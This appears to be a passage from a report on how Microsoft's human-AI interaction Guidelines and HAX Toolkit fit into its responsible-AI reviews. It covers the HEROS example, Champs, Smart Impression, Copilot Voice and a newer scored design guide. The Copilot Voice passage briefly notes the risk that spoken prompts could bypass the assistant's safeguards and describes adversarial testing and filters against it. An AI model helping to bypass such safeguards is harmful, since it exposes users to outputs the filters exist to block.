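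Two of the harms in the example concern how people work with the system. A wrong prediction could compromise a patient's recovery if HEROS allocated beds automatically, and staff who misunderstood a prediction might give a patient a bed for too short a time. Microsoft suggests reducing such harms by changing the interface, the features or the training materials. This would be a natural place to point teams to the Guidelines, but neither the template nor the guide mentions them or the HAX Toolkit. Microsoft removed internal links and references from both documents before publishing them, so the versions its employees use may differ.

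The team must get its reviewers' approval before development starts. Each part of the company chooses its own reviewers, and at a minimum the team's manager checks that the form is complete. The Workbook suits this stage because it is a planning tool and the reviewers have only a plan to judge. A team could link to its completed Workbook in the template's space for supplementary material, but Microsoft does not ask for it.

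The team also checks whether any use is sensitive. In the guide, the team decides that every use of HEROS is sensitive and reports the system to the Office of Responsible AI. The team must then meet any further requirements from the Sensitive Uses review.

The Standard's three recommendations to follow the Guidelines apply when the team designs the product. For HEROS, the designers might show staff the reasons for a prediction and let them correct it. They might also warn staff that predictions are less reliable for emergency patients, a weakness foreseen in Microsoft's guide.

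The team must next plan its test of human oversight under goal A5 and set what Microsoft calls Responsible Release Criteria, the results it wants before release. The HEROS team might, for example, want nine in ten staff to notice and correct an implausible prediction. It then runs the test on a near-release version. Because HEROS informs decisions about people, the team must also test whether staff and patients can interpret its output. Microsoft requires teams to keep repeating the interpretation test after release, but does not state this requirement for the oversight test.

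If HEROS misses one of these criteria, the team consults its reviewers and, because the use is sensitive, the Office of Responsible AI. Together they draw up a plan to manage the gap until the team can close it. Microsoft does not say the release must wait, so a product could apparently ship with a known weakness and a documented plan. The team reviews the Impact Assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

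A team could therefore follow all 18 Guidelines and still fail to meet its release criteria. Reviewers might ask a team to follow a particular guideline, but the public rules do not require them to ask.

### Champs and sensitive cases

Teams can get help from Responsible AI Champs, employees whose leaders nominate them to advise colleagues alongside their full-time jobs. In a training unit on its governance, Microsoft says Champs focus on informing decision-makers "instead of policing". They explain the company's principles, help teams carry out prescribed practices, warn leaders about unintended harm and pass on difficult cases. A Champ could well suggest the Guidelines to a team struggling with human oversight, but could not insist on them.

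Microsoft started the Champs programme in 2020 and has since added more senior roles. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to the OECD, says that a corporate vice president now answers for each group's compliance and a division lead runs the process. Champs also work with a mandatory software tool. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's IT organisation, says the tool logs every project and guides developers from the first Impact Assessment to the final review. Teams may come across the Guidelines there if the tool displays the Standard's recommendations as well as its requirements, but this is a guess.

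Champs do more in sensitive cases. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives the example of a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Champ gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the team dealing with the customer. They then referred all three uses to Aether's working group on sensitive uses.

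The working group refused to support using the technology in traffic stops because the group thought it was not mature enough to prevent serious harm when it made mistakes. The group allowed a trial of the two prison uses, provided people kept appropriate control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency and Microsoft exchanged feedback.

In this case Microsoft made human control a condition of its support, which is much stronger than recommending it. However, Microsoft does not say that the Guidelines influenced the condition, and the group that set it was not the one Amershi chaired. The procedure may also be out of date, because the undated page still describes Aether's working group as deciding cases, although the Office of Responsible AI took over these reviews in 2019.

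### Two reviewed products

Microsoft gave the OECD more detail about two products that went through Sensitive Uses review. One was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report. The main risk was that a draft would not match the radiologist's findings, for instance by leaving out a finding or adding one.

Several of the safeguards closely resemble the Guidelines. Smart Impression produces a draft only when the radiologist asks for one with a button or voice command, and the radiologist can edit or discard it. These features correspond to the guidelines on calling up, correcting and dismissing a system. A message warns that the draft needs review, and the draft cannot enter the patient's record until the radiologist signs it off. Customers also receive a document on the feature's capabilities and limitations.

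Smart Impression is the best public example of a reviewed product that does what the Guidelines recommend. But Microsoft attributes the product's safeguards to requirements from its Sensitive Uses team and does not mention the Guidelines. The designers may have used the Guidelines, or they may have arrived at the same features by following ordinary good practice in medical software, where requiring a doctor's signature is not new.

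The results are also hard to interpret. More than 100 radiologists tried the feature on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of the public preview that followed, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. The drafts may have been good, but automation bias would also raise the acceptance rate. The team had practising radiologists evaluate the drafts separately for each release, which could help to distinguish between these explanations, but Microsoft does not give those results.

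The other product was Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's consumer assistant. Reviewers worried that the system might imitate a real person's voice or that spoken prompts could get around its safeguards. The team responded with adversarial testing, further training and filters, including one that blocks any voice too different from those the user can choose. The Guidelines offer little help with such problems, which come more from what the model can produce than from how people use the product.

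Microsoft chose which two cases to describe, a small sample given that employees submitted 396 in 2024 alone. About 77% of those involved generative AI. If many resembled Copilot Voice, the Guidelines would have been relevant to only part of those reviews, but Microsoft does not report how many did.

### Teams that used the Workbook

More direct evidence of Microsoft teams using the Workbook comes from two employees, whose accounts Microsoft published when it launched the HAX Toolkit in July 2021.

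Justin Wagle, a data science manager, had tried the Workbook on Flagged Search, a feature of the company's Family Safety app. Wagle said it helped data scientists, designers and product staff discuss what the technology would mean for users without getting lost in technical detail. It also helped them explain to consumers how the system worked, find where it could go wrong and decide what to do about it. Wagle's team had since made the Workbook part of every project.

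Priscila Angulo Lopez, a senior data scientist on a team that handles security data, said the Workbook session was the only time all the disciplines had met to discuss the machine learning model. The team discovered that a solution already in place would not solve the user's problem in practice. According to Microsoft, finding this out saved a lot of time and resources.

Both accounts are believable and fit what the Workbook was designed to do. Angulo Lopez's is more informative because it includes a specific discovery, while Wagle does not name a feature of Flagged Search that changed. Even so, the benefit may have come mainly from getting everyone into one room, and a meeting with a different agenda might have exposed the same mistake.

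These are also two success stories that Microsoft selected for a product announcement. The company does not say how many teams tried the Workbook, how many stopped using it, or whether products made with it caused users fewer problems. The accounts predate version 2 of the Standard, so they cannot show how teams used the Workbook to meet that version's requirements.

The announcement includes one account from outside Microsoft. Julie Stanford, who runs a design firm and teaches at Stanford University, had a client whose product could not learn from its mistakes, although users expected it to. She used the two guidelines on expectations to explain the problem to the client. This is a good example of the Guidelines helping a designer diagnose a problem, but it did not involve Microsoft's reviews.

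### Who helps the designers

The Workbook takes time and expertise, so teams benefit from having specialists to turn to. UC Today's *Microsoft Axed AI Ethics Team* (2023), relying on other news reports, said Microsoft had dissolved one source of such help, its Ethics and Society team, in March 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs. The team had identified risks in products that used AI. It was separate from both Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, which survived.

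Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people "within our product teams" who made sure the company followed its AI principles, and that it had also expanded the Office of Responsible AI. This is a reasonable defence if the new staff could do the same work, and specialists inside a product team may well have more effect than a central group. But Microsoft gave no figures and did not say how many of these people could help with design.

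In April 2025 Microsoft counted more than 540 employees in its responsible AI community, over half of them working on the subject full time. That total covers engineering, research, policy and work with customers, and Microsoft does not say how many of these employees advise teams on how people will use a product.

### Aether's studies before release

In Aether's Laser studies of GitHub Copilot and GPT-4, experts examined what the pre-release versions could do and which behaviours might be harmful. According to Eric Horvitz's website, they recommended safeguards, more research and ongoing review of their conclusions. Horvitz does not describe this guidance as a step in the approval process or say which recommendations the product teams adopted.

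Horvitz's account does not connect Amershi or the HAIC working group with either study, but it names none of the participants, so she could have been involved. Her group's expertise would have been useful for Copilot, since programmers have to judge whether the code it suggests is right.

### Reviews and design guidance now

Microsoft reports that it carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. About 30% of those releases involved AI agents. Microsoft's summary of this work mentions new tests, filters and controls for agents, such as requiring a person's approval before an irreversible action. It does not mention the Guidelines or the HAX Toolkit.

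Microsoft's report to the OECD does not mention the guidelines either, though it describes at length how the company manages risk. The company does say that reviews of healthcare products often look for ways to reduce overreliance. It also cites newer research on the problem, including work on highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer. In the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft refers to "tools and practices that operationalize high-level norms", which could describe the Toolkit but also many other things.

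The clearest sign of change is in Microsoft's current guidance for designers, an undated web guide called *Responsible AI*. The guide, which shares its title with the article on the IT organisation, is meant to complement the Standard. It has five principles: be transparent, set appropriate expectations, prevent overreliance, keep users in control and collect feedback. Much of its detail resembles that of the Guidelines, though it mentions neither the Guidelines nor the Toolkit. Designers should make clear what the AI can and cannot do, explain its output, let users correct it and give them settings for its general behaviour.

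Unlike the Guidelines, these principles are scored, and a low score can delay a release. Assessors score a design from 0 to 3 on each criterion, and a total below 75% means the team must make changes and return for another review. A score of 0 or 1 on overreliance is an automatic fail. A product with a 1 on overreliance and full marks on the other eight criteria would score 25 out of 27, or 93%, and would still have to change before release. Products that use agents also fail automatically if they do not properly tell users when an agent is active and how much it can do on its own.

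The guide also departs from some of the earlier advice. A music service's phrase "we think you'll like" was once an example of following the Guidelines, but it would now lose marks for using "we" and for suggesting that an AI thinks. Microsoft now worries that such language makes people trust a system too much. Under the guide, designers should add some friction so that users stop and check the output, whereas several of the Guidelines aim to make interaction more efficient.

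If Microsoft applies this scoring widely, interface design now has a firmer place in its reviews than the 2022 Standard gave it. But the guide does not specify which products need a score, and some of its rules are muddled. For example, a design must score at least 2 on every criterion to earn a B, but the entry for that grade also explains what to do about zeros. The overlap with the Guidelines suggests that the new principles may draw on the work of Amershi and her colleagues, though Microsoft does not credit anyone for them.
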